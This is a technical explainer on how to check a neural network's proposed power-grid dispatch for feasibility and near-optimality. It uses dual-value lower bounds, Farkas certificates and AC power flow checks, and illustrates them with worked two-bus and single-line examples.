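# How to Check a Learned Grid Dispatch for Feasibility and for Optimality

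## What a dispatch is and what has to be checked

A power grid stores very little energy, so generation has to match demand at every moment. The system operator, the organisation responsible for this balance, tells each running generator how much to produce over the coming period. This set of outputs is called a dispatch. US operators compute a new dispatch every five minutes using a solver, which is optimisation software that looks for the cheapest outputs the equipment can safely deliver.

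Researchers have also trained neural networks that propose a dispatch directly from the demand figures in milliseconds. Anyone with the grid model can check whether the proposed dispatch stays within the limits. It is harder to establish whether it is close to the cheapest, because that also depends on the other possible dispatches.

### The grid as an optimisation problem

Engineers model the grid as a network of buses and branches. A bus is a point where generators, customers and lines meet, typically a substation, and a branch is a line or transformer that joins two buses. Public test cases range from 14 buses to tens of thousands. The largest case distributed with *PGLearn* (Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2025) is a model of the US Midwest with 23,643 buses, 33,739 branches and 5,646 generators.

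A generator limit is the lowest or highest output a generator can sustain. A line limit is the most power a line may carry, usually because the conductor heats up as the flow rises. Power balance means that total generation equals total demand, plus losses if the model counts them. Operators also keep some capacity in reserve in case a generator fails.

Economic dispatch is the problem of choosing the cheapest outputs for generators that are already running. In the version that Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Optimization Learning*, takes as his running example, the operator chooses outputs p and reserves r to minimise

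c(p) + M × (total overload on the lines)

where c(p) is the cost of generation and M is a high penalty price. Total output must equal total demand, total reserve must reach a required level, and each generator's output plus its reserve must fit under its maximum. The line limits are soft: the model allows an overload and charges for it. Van Hentenryck notes that US operators model them this way too. A dispatch that overloads a line can therefore count as feasible, so a claim that some method "always returns a feasible dispatch" means little until one knows which limits are hard.

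Optimal power flow (OPF) is dispatch that accounts for the physics of the network. AC-OPF uses the full equations of alternating current, in which voltages and flows depend on each other nonlinearly. DC-OPF replaces them with a linear approximation that tracks only active power (the part that does useful work) and fixes every voltage magnitude at its nominal value. DC-OPF is much easier to solve, and Klamkin and his co-authors point out that such linear models are closer to what electricity markets solve every day. Because of the simplification, however, a dispatch can pass every test in the DC model and still push a voltage out of range on the real grid.

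Unit commitment comes before dispatch. Large generators take hours to start and cannot run below a minimum output, so the operator decides in advance which units to switch on over the next day or more. *PowerMarketJax* (2026), a simulator of electricity markets, follows the usual order, in which the day-ahead market fixes the commitment and the real-time market then adjusts only the outputs of the committed units. Commitment is a much harder problem than dispatch because each unit is either on or off, so the number of possible schedules grows exponentially with the number of units and hours.

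### Predict and repair

A learned proxy is a trained model used in place of the solver. To build one, researchers typically solve many cases with a conventional solver, record each case's demand and dispatch, and train a neural network until its outputs are close to the solver's.

If the predicted outputs add up to 1% less than demand, the dispatch is infeasible, however closely it resembles the right answer. Penalizing violations during training helps, sometimes a lot, but Van Hentenryck reports that the network still almost always violates some constraint on cases outside its training data. His proxies therefore add a repair step that moves the prediction to a feasible point.

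For power balance the repair is simple. If the predicted total falls short of demand, every generator moves up by the same fraction of its remaining headroom. That fraction is

ζ = (demand − predicted total) / (maximum total − predicted total)

and if the prediction is too high, the generators move down towards their minimum outputs in the same way. Suppose that two generators at one bus can produce up to 100 MW and 200 MW, that demand is 180 MW, and that the network predicts 60 and 90. The shortfall is 30 MW and the headroom is 150 MW, so ζ is 0.2. The first generator rises by a fifth of its spare 40 MW, to 68, and the second by a fifth of its spare 110 MW, to 112. The total is now exactly 180. A similar step then shifts output between units when the reserve is too small.

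If the first generator costs $20 per megawatt-hour, the second costs $50, and both have a minimum output of zero, the repaired dispatch costs $6,960 for one hour. Running the first at its maximum of 100 MW and the second at 80 MW would have cost $6,000. The repaired dispatch is feasible but 16% too expensive, and the formula for ζ does not include cost. Researchers can reduce such losses by training the network with the repair step attached, so that it learns predictions that turn out well after the repair. This improves the typical result but guarantees nothing about any particular dispatch.

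### Why operators might want one, and what they use

Solvers can already compute one economic dispatch every five minutes. A proxy is more appealing for problems that need thousands of dispatches, or a much larger one. Because wind and sunshine are uncertain, an operator assessing risk over the next few hours would like to compute dispatches for many possible weather outcomes. According to POWER Magazine's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, an article on US research awards of July 2026, Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory said there are billions of plausible scenarios and operators evaluate only a handful.

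In *AI for Power Systems*, slides for a January 2025 talk, Van Hentenryck (2025) reports cutting the time for a real-time risk assessment from 15 minutes to 5 seconds. He also reports cutting the time for a security-constrained OPF, in which the dispatch must also survive the loss of a generator or line, from more than two and a half hours to under 10 milliseconds. These are a researcher's figures for his own methods, and they describe speed rather than use in a control room.

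Grid operators use machine learning mostly to forecast. ISO New England has predicted demand with neural networks for over 20 years, and Zheng (2025), in *AI in Grid Operations and Planning*, calls this the most successful application in grid operations. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas operator ERCOT, describes working tools that forecast battery charge and large flexible loads. It lists a faster security-constrained OPF only as a potential use, although ERCOT says the present calculation is slow enough to limit how much it can study in real time.

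Operators can check a forecast against actual demand a few hours later. MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, could count six missed calls by its machine-learning risk predictor, according to RTO Insider's *MISO Usage, Outages Up in Fall 2025*. Operators can't check in the same way whether a dispatch was the cheapest, because they never observe what the alternatives would have cost.

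Some systems advise more directly on grid operation. The California operator has a pilot that screens requests to take equipment out for maintenance, and Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, write that operators will keep the final decision. The nearest thing to a learned dispatch in regular operation may be a voltage controller in Japan's Nagano region, although it does not choose the cheapest generation. *Special Report for SC C2 Power System Operation and Control* (Oliveira, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), a survey of papers for a conference of grid engineers, describes how models trained offline recommend settings to the controller online. The operational results show fewer switching operations, with voltages still inside their target ranges.

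Learned methods for the scheduling problem itself are mostly still in research and trials. Argonne's *Artificial Intelligence for Improved Grid Operations and Planning* describes a method that learns from past unit commitment problems to solve new ones about 12 times faster. MISO hosted successful tests of an early version. According to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services set out in 2026 to test AI tools for operators in the laboratory's operations centre. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-guided real-time AC optimal transmission switching*, use a learned model to choose which lines to switch off. The model does not guarantee feasibility and only guides a classical optimisation method.

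None of these operators reports sending generators binding instructions directly from a trained network. Later news from 2026 is consistent with this. Walton (2026), in *Machine Learning Curves*, describes joint work by ERCOT and MIT on connecting new projects to the grid, which is a planning task. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that utilities use AI for maintenance and demand forecasts, and that outputs nobody can audit are one of the obstacles to wider use.

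### Four claims about a proposed dispatch

Auditing a dispatch can mean several things. Someone who puts one forward may be claiming any of the following:

1. It obeys every constraint of the stated model, within a stated tolerance.
2. No other feasible dispatch is cheaper by more than a stated amount.
3. The accompanying prices support it: at those prices, no generator would earn more by producing a different amount.
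4. If it leaves some customers without power, no dispatch could have served all the load.

Whether a dispatch is feasible depends only on that dispatch and the model, regardless of whether the numbers came from a solver, a neural network or a guess. To test feasibility in a linear model, one adds up the outputs, compares each with its limits, multiplies the power injected at each bus by a fixed table of factors to get the flow on every branch, and compares those flows with the line limits. This calculation is quick even for the Midwest case. With the full AC equations, one also needs the voltages, which a power flow calculation supplies.

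The claim about cost has a different logical form because it covers every feasible dispatch q, and there are infinitely many. It is true if every q costs at least as much as the proposal minus the stated amount. A single feasible dispatch below that bound refutes the claim, as 100 and 80 MW did for the repaired dispatch above, but a million failed attempts to find one do not prove it. The better dispatch is obvious with two generators, but not with 5,646 generators and congested lines.

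Checking prices also means considering everything else each generator could have produced. In the two-generator example, the owner of the $20 unit is willing to stay at 68 MW only if the price is exactly $20, because at any higher price more output would bring more profit. The owner of the $50 unit is willing to stay at 112 MW only if the price is exactly $50. Both units are at the same bus and face the same price, so no price supports this dispatch, even though it is feasible.

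The distinction matters most to the public when load is shed. Experiments in *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark* (2026) show that a dispatch can leave load unserved without any real shortage. The researchers took the on/off schedules that a conventional solver had produced for 100 test cases and dispatched the same units against the same demand in two ways. A method that chose the cheapest outputs one hour at a time left an average of 5.8 MWh unserved per case and met all the constraints in only 80% of cases. A method that looked four hours ahead left an average of less than 0.01 MWh unserved and met all the constraints in every case. Generators can change output only so fast, and the hourly method presumably left some of them too low to climb in time. Its dispatch did not cover the load, but that does not show that the load had to go unserved.

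### Dual values and the optimality certificate

The claim that a dispatch is optimal covers infinitely many alternatives, but it can still have a short proof. The proof usually consists of dual values, one for each constraint. A dual value measures how much the lowest possible cost would change if its constraint shifted by one unit. For the power balance constraint at a bus, it is the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour there. Markets derive the locational marginal price, which is the price of electricity at that bus, from the dual values.

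The same numbers also give a lower bound on the cost of any feasible dispatch. In a linear dispatch problem, any dual values that meet a known set of conditions yield such a bound through a short calculation, even if they are not the best ones. For the two generators above, a dual value of $50 on the power balance gives a bound of $6,000, which is the cost of the cheapest dispatch. A dual value of $45 gives a looser but still valid bound of $5,600, so an error in the dual values can weaken the conclusion without making it false.

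Data of this kind are an optimality certificate. The recipient can use them to recompute the lower bound without trusting the sender, and then calculate the certified gap, which is the cost of the proposed dispatch minus the bound, as a percentage of the bound. For the repaired dispatch, the gap is 16% with the better dual value and about 24% with the worse one. A certificate can also show that some load had to go unserved. If demand were 320 MW, it would be enough to show that the two maximum outputs add up to only 300 MW. On a larger network, the proof is a weighted combination of the constraints, chosen so that no dispatch can satisfy the result.

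AC-OPF and unit commitment are not linear problems, so the lower bound usually comes from a relaxation. This is an easier problem that admits every feasible dispatch of the original and others besides, so its minimum cannot exceed the true one. Klamkin and colleagues see a key advantage of convex relaxations in their dual solutions, which give valid certificates for checking a neural network's predictions.

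A solver for linear problems normally returns the dual values along with the dispatch, because it uses them to determine when to stop. A network trained only to predict the dispatch does not return them, and often its training data did not include them either. Klamkin and his co-authors observe that OPFData, an earlier public collection of AC-OPF cases on networks of up to 13,659 buses, has no dual solutions. Their own collection of more than ten million cases includes them throughout. Researchers can use such data to train a second network that predicts dual values, and Van Hentenryck adds a final step that completes the prediction so that the resulting bound is always valid.

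## A two-bus dispatch checked by hand

A network of two buses and one line is small enough to check on paper. Each bus has some demand and one generator:

| Bus | Demand | Generator | Output range | Cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 MW | G1 | 0 to 200 MW | $20 |
| B | 150 MW | G2 | 0 to 150 MW | $50 |

The line between the two buses carries at most 100 MW in either direction. For simplicity, we assume that this limit is hard and that the line has no losses.

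G1 is cheaper than G2 and could cover all 200 MW of demand, but the line can carry only 100 MW to B. The cheapest dispatch therefore runs G1 at 150 MW, with 50 MW used at A and 100 MW sent to B, and runs G2 at 50 MW. This costs 150 × 20 + 50 × 50 = $5,500 for one hour.

Suppose a trained model proposes 140 MW from G1 and 60 MW from G2 instead. Both outputs are within range. Bus A uses 50 MW, so the line carries the other 90 MW, which is under its limit of 100 MW. At bus B, that 90 MW and the 60 MW from G2 add up to 150 MW, exactly the demand. The proposal passes every test and costs $5,800.

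These tests don't detect the extra $300 because none of them uses the generators' costs. If the two generators swapped costs, every test would give the same result, even though the proposal would then cost $8,200 against a minimum of $5,500. In this example, the line's 10 MW of spare capacity might suggest a problem, since an expensive generator is running at the far end. Spare capacity is not a reliable warning sign on a network with thousands of lines, because most of them have some even in the cheapest dispatch.

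### A lower bound from two prices

Showing how far $5,800 can be from the minimum requires a lower bound. The two outputs are g1 and g2, and f is the flow from A to B, negative if power flows the other way. Power balance requires g1 = 50 + f at A and g2 + f = 150 at B.

Now drop these two requirements and charge for breaking them. Pick a price a for bus A and a price b for bus B. Any shortfall at a bus costs that bus's price per megawatt-hour, and any surplus earns the same price. The adjusted cost is

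20 g1 + 50 g2 + a (50 + f − g1) + b (150 − f − g2)

If a dispatch balances, both brackets are zero and the adjusted cost equals the real cost. The relaxed problem allows every feasible dispatch and many that do not balance, so the lowest adjusted cost is a lower bound on the real cost of any feasible dispatch.

The relaxation is easy to solve because g1, g2 and f no longer depend on one another. Collecting the terms gives

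50a + 150b + (20 − a) g1 + (50 − b) g2 + (a − b) f

and each of the three unknowns can take its best value separately. If a is below $20, G1 costs more to run than its output earns, so its best output is zero. If a is above $20, its best output is 200 MW. G2 follows the same rule with $50 and 150 MW. The line does best by moving 100 MW from the bus with the lower price to the bus with the higher one. The minimum is therefore

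L(a, b) = 50a + 150b + 200 min(0, 20 − a) + 150 min(0, 50 − b) − 100 |a − b|

Four pairs of prices give these bounds, with the certified gap of the $5,800 proposal in the last column:

| Prices (a, b) | Demand terms | G1 term | G2 term | Line term | Lower bound | Certified gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 50) | 8,500 | 0 | 0 | −3,000 | $5,500 | 5.5% |
| (20, 48) | 8,200 | 0 | 0 | −2,800 | $5,400 | 7.4% |
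| (20, 20) | 4,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $4,000 | 45% |
| (60, 60) | 12,000 | −8,000 | −1,500 | 0 | $2,500 | 132% |

All four bounds are correct because L(a, b) never exceeds the cost of a feasible dispatch, whatever the prices. This property is called weak duality. The prices (20, 50) give a better bound, equal to the cost of the dispatch with 150 and 50 MW, so that dispatch must be optimal.

Strong duality guarantees that such prices exist. If a linear problem has an optimal solution, some set of dual values gives a bound equal to the minimum cost. Linear programming needs no further conditions for this, as *Guaranteed Accuracy for Conic Programming Problems in Vector Lattices* (2007) points out, but other convex problems may need one. *Dual Lagrangian Learning for Conic Optimization* (Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2024) gives the example of Slater's condition, which requires a point that satisfies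 the inequalities strictly. Weak duality holds without it, so the bounds in those problems are still correct even if the best one is below the minimum.

The price pair (20, 20) gives a bound of $4,000. The line term vanishes because the prices at both buses are equal, so the bound is what the hour would cost if the line had no limit and G1 supplied everyone. This bound is correct but useless for judging a dispatch on a network where the line is the main constraint.

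### Reading the gap

With the prices (20, 48), the certified gap is $400, or 7.4% of the lower bound. The proposal costs $300 more than the minimum, and the other $100 comes from the imperfect price at B. A small certified gap proves that the dispatch is close to optimal, but a large one may mean a bad dispatch, bad prices or both, because a recipient who doesn't know the minimum cannot separate these two amounts.

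Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, divide by the lower bound because it can't exceed the unknown minimum cost. The percentage can therefore overstate, but not understate, how far the dispatch is from the cheapest. In the example it is 7.4%, while the true excess is 5.5% of the minimum. The percentage requires a positive lower bound, and poor enough prices can give a negative one.

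The gap can also be broken down by component. At the prices (20, 48), each megawatt of unused line capacity adds the $28 price difference to the gap, so the 10 MW the proposal leaves unused add $280. Each megawatt from G2 costs $2 more than the price at B, so its 60 MW add $120. Together these account for the $400. On a large network, the same breakdown could show an engineer which lines and generators are responsible for most of the gap. With imperfect prices, it will attribute some of the gap to the wrong components, as it does here with G2.

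### Why the source of the prices does not matter

The formula gives a valid bound for any prices a and b, because the derivation did not depend on where they came from. They could be the output of a solver that stopped early, yesterday's prices, the prediction of a neural network trained to produce dual values, or numbers a hostile sender made up. Bad prices only make the sender's own dispatch look worse.

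The same is true of any linear problem with limits on all its variables. Suppose the problem is to minimise cᵀx subject to Ax ≥ d, with every variable xⱼ between a lower limit lⱼ and an upper limit uⱼ. Take any non-negative guess y for the dual values of the constraints Ax ≥ d, and compute r = c − Aᵀy. Each rⱼ is the cost of one more unit of xⱼ after crediting it with what it contributes to the constraints. The lower bound is

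dᵀy + the sum over j of min(lⱼ rⱼ, uⱼ rⱼ)

The dual value of an equality constraint, such as power balance, can have either sign. In the example, the three values of r are 20 − a, 50 − b and a − b.

Tanneau and Van Hentenryck describe the calculation as completing the dual solution. The limits on the variables also have dual values, and fixing y determines the best choice for them. If rⱼ is positive, it becomes the dual value of the lower limit, and if it is negative, its absolute value becomes the dual value of the upper limit. For the prices (20, 48), the dual values are $28 for the line limit and $2 for the minimum output of G2. They prove that the completion gives the strongest bound for the guessed y, and they extend the formula to nonlinear convex problems with bounded variables.

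The limits have to be finite. If the line in the example had no limit, any difference between a and b would let the relaxation move unlimited power at a profit, and the bound would be minus infinity. The pair (20, 48) would then be useless as a bound, though (20, 20) would give the exact answer. Tanneau and Van Hentenryck argue that this rarely causes trouble in practice, because decision variables usually stand for physical quantities with natural limits, such as a generator's maximum output.

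Soft line limits put no ceiling on the overload. If the model adds a penalty of M for each megawatt of overload, the bound stays finite as long as the prices at the two ends of the line differ by no more than M. If they differ by more, the bound falls without limit as the overload grows. Klamkin and colleagues set M to 150,000 in their dispatch model and restrict the predicted dual values for line flows to the range from −M to M.

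The recipient still has to trust the demands, costs and limits, because the calculation may not reveal an error in them. Suppose the line's limit is 100 MW but the data file lists it as 95. The proposal sends only 90 MW across, so it still passes the feasibility tests. But the bound at the prices (20, 50) rises to $5,650, above the true minimum, and the certified gap falls to 2.7%.

### What the check costs

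Checking feasibility took seven comparisons and two additions or subtractions, and computing the proposal's cost took three more steps, for a total of twelve. Computing the lower bound took five multiplications, seven additions or subtractions, and three comparisons, for a total of fifteen.

The two calculations still take similar amounts of work on larger networks because both use the matrix A. The feasibility test multiplies A by the dispatch, and the bound calculation multiplies the transpose of A by the prices, so each uses every non-zero entry once. Keil and Jansson (2006), in *Computational Experience with Rigorous Error Bounds for the Netlib Linear Programming Library*, state that computing the bound takes on the order of n² operations for n variables when every variable has finite limits. They computed such bounds for Netlib, a well-known collection of practical problems. FIT2D was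 one of the few problems with finite limits on all its variables, and computing its lower bound took 0.3% of the time the solver needed for an approximate solution.

Finding good prices is the hard part, because the best ones solve a linear problem of their own, called the dual problem, which is generally about as hard as the original. The relaxation's solution does show which way to adjust the prices. At (20, 48), its cheapest solution keeps G2 off and fills the line, which leaves B 50 MW short. Each $1 increase in the price at B therefore raises the bound by $50 until the price reaches $50. Above that, G2 runs at full output and B has a surplus of 100 MW, so each further dollar lowers the bound by $100.

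These slopes also determine how much an error in the prices lowers the bound. The bound falls by $150 if the price at A is $1 too low and by $50 if it is $1 too high. The drop is proportional to the error, so nearly correct prices, such as a well-trained network might predict, give a nearly tight bound.

Good prices for a bound are not automatically good prices to charge customers, since the best dual values need not be unique.

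### When load has to go unserved

Demand at B now rises to 260 MW, which brings total demand to 310 MW. The two generators can produce 350 MW, so judging by totals alone, no load should need to be shed. Suppose the model proposes 140 MW from G1, 150 MW from G2, and 20 MW of load shedding at B. The line brings 90 MW to B, which with the 150 MW from G2 serves 240 MW. The 20 MW of shed load makes up the rest of the 260 MW, so the proposal passes the balance test.

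B can receive more than this. G2 can supply up to 150 MW and the line up to 100 MW, a total of 250 MW, so only 10 MW has to be shed. G1 would need to produce 150 MW instead of 140 MW. The balance test does not detect the unnecessary shedding because it accepts any amount of unserved load that makes the totals match.

That refutes the claim that 20 MW had to go unserved. To prove that at least 10 MW must, it is enough to add up three lines. If B sheds nothing, then

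260 − g2 − f = 0

g2 − 150 ≤ 0

f − 100 ≤ 0

The unknowns on the left side of the sum cancel, leaving 10 ≤ 0. This is false, so no dispatch can satisfy all three constraints. If B sheds s megawatts, the first constraint becomes 260 − s − g2 − f = 0 and the sum becomes 10 − s ≤ 0, so B must shed at least 10 megawatts.

Farkas' lemma, named after the Hungarian mathematician Gyula Farkas, extends this argument to every system of linear equations and inequalities. Chevalier and Wheeler (2025), in *Identifying the Smallest Adversarial Load Perturbations that Render DC-OPF Infeasible*, state it for constraints of the form Ax + b = 0 and Cx + d ≤ 0. Either some x satisfies them all, or there are weights λ and μ, with every entry of μ non-negative, such that

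λᵀA + μᵀC = 0 and λᵀb + μᵀd > 0

In the weighted sum of the constraints, the unknowns cancel, leaving the contradiction that a positive number is at most zero. Exactly one of the two cases holds, so every genuine shortage in a linear model has a proof of this kind. In the example the weights are all 1. On a real network they may be fractions spread over hundreds of constraints, but a checker still only has to multiply and add. A solver can supply the weights. *HALO-LP* (2026) describes a method whose equations can yield either an optimal solution with its dual values or a Farkas certificate.

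The price formula leads to the same conclusion. With 260 MW of demand at B, a price of $20 at A and any price b above $50 at B, the lower bound is 10,500 + 10b, where the coefficient 10 is B's shortfall in MW. The bound grows without limit as b rises, so no dispatch of finite cost can serve all the load.

Many dispatch models allow load shedding at a high penalty price. If the penalty is $10,000 per megawatt-hour, setting b to 10,000 gives a bound of $110,500, which equals the cost of running both generators at 150 MW and shedding 10 MW. The proposal that sheds 20 MW costs $210,300 and has a certified gap of 90%.

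The penalty adds unnecessary shedding to the cost of a dispatch, but on a large system it may be only a small percentage of the total. If an hour of generation costs $1 million, a certified gap of 1% could include $10,000 of avoidable cost, which at the same penalty is one megawatt-hour of unnecessary shedding. An auditor who cares about lost load should bound the amount of shedding directly, using the same formula with a cost of 1 for each megawatt shed and 0 for generation. With a price of 0 at A and 1 at B, the bound is 260 − 150 − 100 = 10 MW.

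A certificate covers only the alternatives in the model. Suppose G2 produced 60 MW in the previous hour and can increase its output by at most 50 MW per hour. B can then receive at most 210 MW, and a valid certificate shows that 50 MW must go unserved this hour. The shortage might still have been avoidable if G2 had started increasing its output earlier, as was probably the case in the EPRI benchmark experiments. To rule out such alternatives, the certificate must cover all the hours together.

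Proving a shortage at a given demand is much easier than finding how close a network is to a shortage. Chevalier and Wheeler searched for the smallest change in demand that leaves a DC-OPF problem with no feasible dispatch. In this search, the weights and the demand are both unknown and multiply each other, so the problem is no longer linear. On a 14-bus network, a commercial solver found the right answer, but after an hour its lower bound on the size of the change was still zero.

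Chevalier and Wheeler got better results by also looking for a rule by which the generators could respond to every smaller change. They closed the gap to within 1% on six of seven networks, but it remained at about 30% on the largest, which had 118 buses. In their 57-bus case, the smallest harmful change combined slight increases and decreases in many loads, so an operator would be unlikely to recognise it as dangerous from the totals.

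### Rounding errors

So far the arithmetic has been exact. Computers normally use floating point, which rounds numbers to about 16 significant digits, and solvers accept small constraint violations. *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer programming*, a 2004 paper by Neumaier and Shcherbina, warns that this occasionally leads to wrong solutions even when all the coefficients are small integers.

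A small error in the dual values can make a bound false. Suppose that, with the original demand of 150 MW at B, a solver reports prices of $20 and $50 but a dual value of $29.999999 for the line instead of exactly $30. Multiplying the reported values by their limits and adding the results gives a bound of $5,500.0001, which is slightly above the true minimum and therefore false. The fix is to compute how far the dual values miss their conditions, here by $0.000001, and add the difference to the line's dual value. This lowers the bound by 0.000001 × 100 = $0.0001, to $5,500.

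*Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming* (Hoen and Gleixner, 2024) gives the general formula, which works for every variable with finite limits and can also repair a Farkas certificate. The correction equals the error times the limit, so the limits should be as tight as possible. If the data file had given the line a limit of 10¹² MW to mean "unlimited", the same tiny error would have lowered the bound by $1 million.

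The repair also involves rounding. A checker can do it in exact fractions, as Hoen and Gleixner do, or use directed rounding, which rounds each step in the direction that can only lower the final bound. A related method, interval arithmetic, carries a lower and an upper value through every step. *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents* (2026) applies it to a wider class of convex problems and subtracts a penalty for all the rounding and data errors. *First-Order Primal-Dual Repairs for Scalable Branch and Bound* (2026) takes a similar approach for methods that improve their dual values step by step. After each step, a user can either repair the dual values or subtract a penalty for the violation. Both options give a valid bound even if the user stops early, and the bounds approach the best one as the method converges.

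These corrections are usually tiny. For almost all of the problems that Keil and Jansson tested, the relative error was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶. Hoen and Gleixner rechecked the decisions of SCIP, an open-source solver for problems with whole-number variables, on 107 test problems. In the vast majority of cases every decision was correct, even though about half of the problems came from a set chosen to be numerically difficult. For a learned dispatch with a certified gap of 1%, poor prices are a much bigger concern than rounding. Rounding matters more for yes-or-no claims with a thin margin. Rounding error could explain a computed shortage of a millionth of a megawatt, though not reasonably one of 10 MW.

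Rounding also affects feasibility. According to *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025), a search method that relies on floating-point arithmetic and error tolerances is unlikely to find an exactly feasible solution. In its exact mode, SCIP therefore fixes the whole-number variables at their rounded values and solves for the rest without rounding error. A dispatch checker would normally accept a small tolerance instead, and the prices show how far that tolerance can lower the cost below a correct lower bound. If a dispatch leaves B short by 0.01 MW and the price there is $50, its cost can be up to $0.50 below the bound.

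Mistakes in the checking program can do more damage than rounding. In *A Review of Computation of Mathematically Rigorous Bounds on Optima*, Guilbeau, Hossain and colleagues reported sign errors in two of the formulas in the 2004 paper. They noticed the errors only because their own optimisation software kept reaching contradictory conclusions. More than 30 later publications had cited the paper without reporting them. On a small investment problem whose true minimum was −18,000, the published formula gave a "lower bound" of about −3,023, while the corrected formula gave −18,963.

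They add that software packages disagree about the sign of dual values, which makes such mistakes easy. If only the prices have the wrong sign, the bound is still valid. For example, putting (−20, −50) into the two-bus formula gives −$11,500, which is a true but useless bound. A wrong sign in the formula can produce a false bound even from perfect prices. The recipient can ignore where the prices came from but has to get the formula's arithmetic right.

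## Checking a learned operating point with an AC power flow

In the linear two-bus model, the generators' outputs determined every flow. In an AC network, the flows also depend on the voltage at each bus, so a learned AC-OPF method has to predict both outputs and voltages, which together make up an operating point.

The voltage at each bus has a magnitude and an angle. The angle measures how far the voltage wave runs ahead of the wave at a reference bus, and active power mostly flows from larger angles to smaller ones. The lines also carry reactive power, measured in megavolt-amperes reactive (Mvar). Reactive power does no useful work, but generators and other equipment have to supply the right amount to keep the voltages in range.

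The full check has five steps:

1. Insert the proposed voltages and angles into the AC equations, which give the power leaving each bus along its lines.
2. Subtract this from generation minus demand at the bus. The difference is the mismatch.
3. Run a power flow, which adjusts the voltages and angles until the mismatch is almost zero.
4. Read off how much the balancing generator now has to produce.
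5. Test every voltage, generator and line against its limits again, because the power flow has changed them.

For bus i, the AC equations for active power P and reactive power Q are

Pᵢ = Vᵢ × the sum over j of Vⱼ (Gᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ)

Qᵢ = Vᵢ × the sum over j of Vⱼ (Gᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ − Bᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ)

where V is a voltage magnitude, θᵢⱼ is the angle at bus i minus the angle at bus j, and G and B are constants that follow from the resistance and reactance of the lines. Only bus i and its direct neighbours contribute to each sum, so inserting a proposed point takes a handful of operations per line.

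### One line by hand

For a line with a reactance of 0.1 per unit and no resistance, with the voltages at both ends held at 1.0 per unit, the equation for active power reduces to P = sin θ / 0.1, where θ is the difference in voltage angle between the two ends. "Per unit" means a multiple of a base value, so with a base of 100 MVA, one unit of power is 100 MW.

The customer at the far end needs 100 MW, or 1.0 per unit, which requires an angle of 5.74 degrees, whose sine is 0.1. If a trained model predicts 5.0 degrees, the line carries only 87.2 MW. The prediction is less than one degree off, but the mismatch is 12.8 MW.

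Newton's method finds this angle by treating the curve as a straight line near the current guess. At 5.0 degrees, raising the angle by one degree would add about 17.4 MW, so the method closes the 12.8 MW mismatch by raising it by 12.8/17.4, or 0.74 degrees. The mismatch is then 0.008 MW, and a second step makes it negligible. On a real network, each step adjusts all the unknown voltages and angles together by solving a large system of linear equations.

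The line also needs reactive power. To hold both voltages at 1.0, each end has to supply (1 − cos θ)/0.1, which is 5.0 Mvar. If the equipment at the far end can't supply any, the voltage there falls to 0.995 and the near end has to supply 10.1 Mvar. Line ratings apply to real and reactive power combined. Together, 100 MW and 5.0 Mvar make 100.1 MVA, so a line rated at 100 MVA would pass in the DC model but fail in the AC model.

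The power flow has a second solution at 174.26 degrees, whose sine is also 0.1. Newton's method finds it from a starting guess of 170 degrees, and the mismatch is again zero. But each end would have to supply 1,995 Mvar, which would exceed any realistic limit on reactive power.

A power flow cannot hold every generator at its proposed output, because the losses depend on voltages that are still unknown. Engineers therefore let the output of one generator, called the balancing or slack generator, vary to make up the difference. If the line had a resistance of 0.01 per unit, it would lose about 1 MW, and a balancing generator at the near end would have to produce 101 MW. The balancing generator also absorbs any error in the model's predicted total. *Residual Power Flow for Neural Solvers* (2026) describes a neural network that estimates how much the balancing generator's output has to change.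 Most of its errors are below 0.001 per unit, and engineers can identify the outliers from the size of the mismatch.

### Where the errors go

A power flow removes the mismatch, but the prediction error behind it usually reappears as a broken limit. Arowolo and Cremer (2025), in *Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, measured this on a network with 118 buses. The last layer of their model keeps every predicted voltage and generator output within its limits, so the raw predictions mainly violate power balance and line limits. They then ran a power flow on each prediction:

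| Average violation, per unit | Before the power flow | After the power flow |
|---|---|---|
| Active power balance | 0.0004 | 0 |
| Line limits | 0.0038 | 0.0001 |
| Voltage limits | 0 | less than 0.0001 |
| Active generation limits | 0 | 0.0003 |
| Reactive generation limits | 0 | 0.0492 |

In the worst case, active generation was 106 MW outside its limits after the power flow, and reactive generation was 397 Mvar outside. The 106 MW violation must be at the balancing generator, because the power flow changes no other generator's active output. Arowolo and Cremer did not enforce reactive limits during the power flow, though they note that this can be done by fixing a generator's reactive output at its limit and letting its voltage vary. Their reactive mismatch also rose tenfold, which they do not explain. A converged power flow should not leave such a mismatch, so the reactive figures are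 less certain than the others.

The average mismatch can be small even when some cases are very bad. The average active mismatch before the power flow was about 0.04 MW, but the largest in the test set was 1,690 MW.

Whoever runs the check can partly choose which limits the prediction errors will violate. *Revisiting Deep AC-OPF* (2025) computes the generators' outputs from predicted voltages, which can push generators out of range. Starting from the predicted outputs would keep the generators within their limits but might put voltages out of range. On a 30-bus network, a linear regression came within 0.03% of the optimal cost on average, but its violation rate was 9% for active generation limits and 15% for reactive ones.

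*ML-OPF-Bench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) put the setpoints of twelve learned methods through the same Newton power flow. A setpoint is a value the operator can fix directly, such as a generator's active output or the voltage at its bus. On a 300-bus grid, a plain neural network's dispatch cost 0.7% more than the solver's on average. Its worst reactive power violation in each case averaged 0.22 per unit, and its worst line overload averaged 1.3%.

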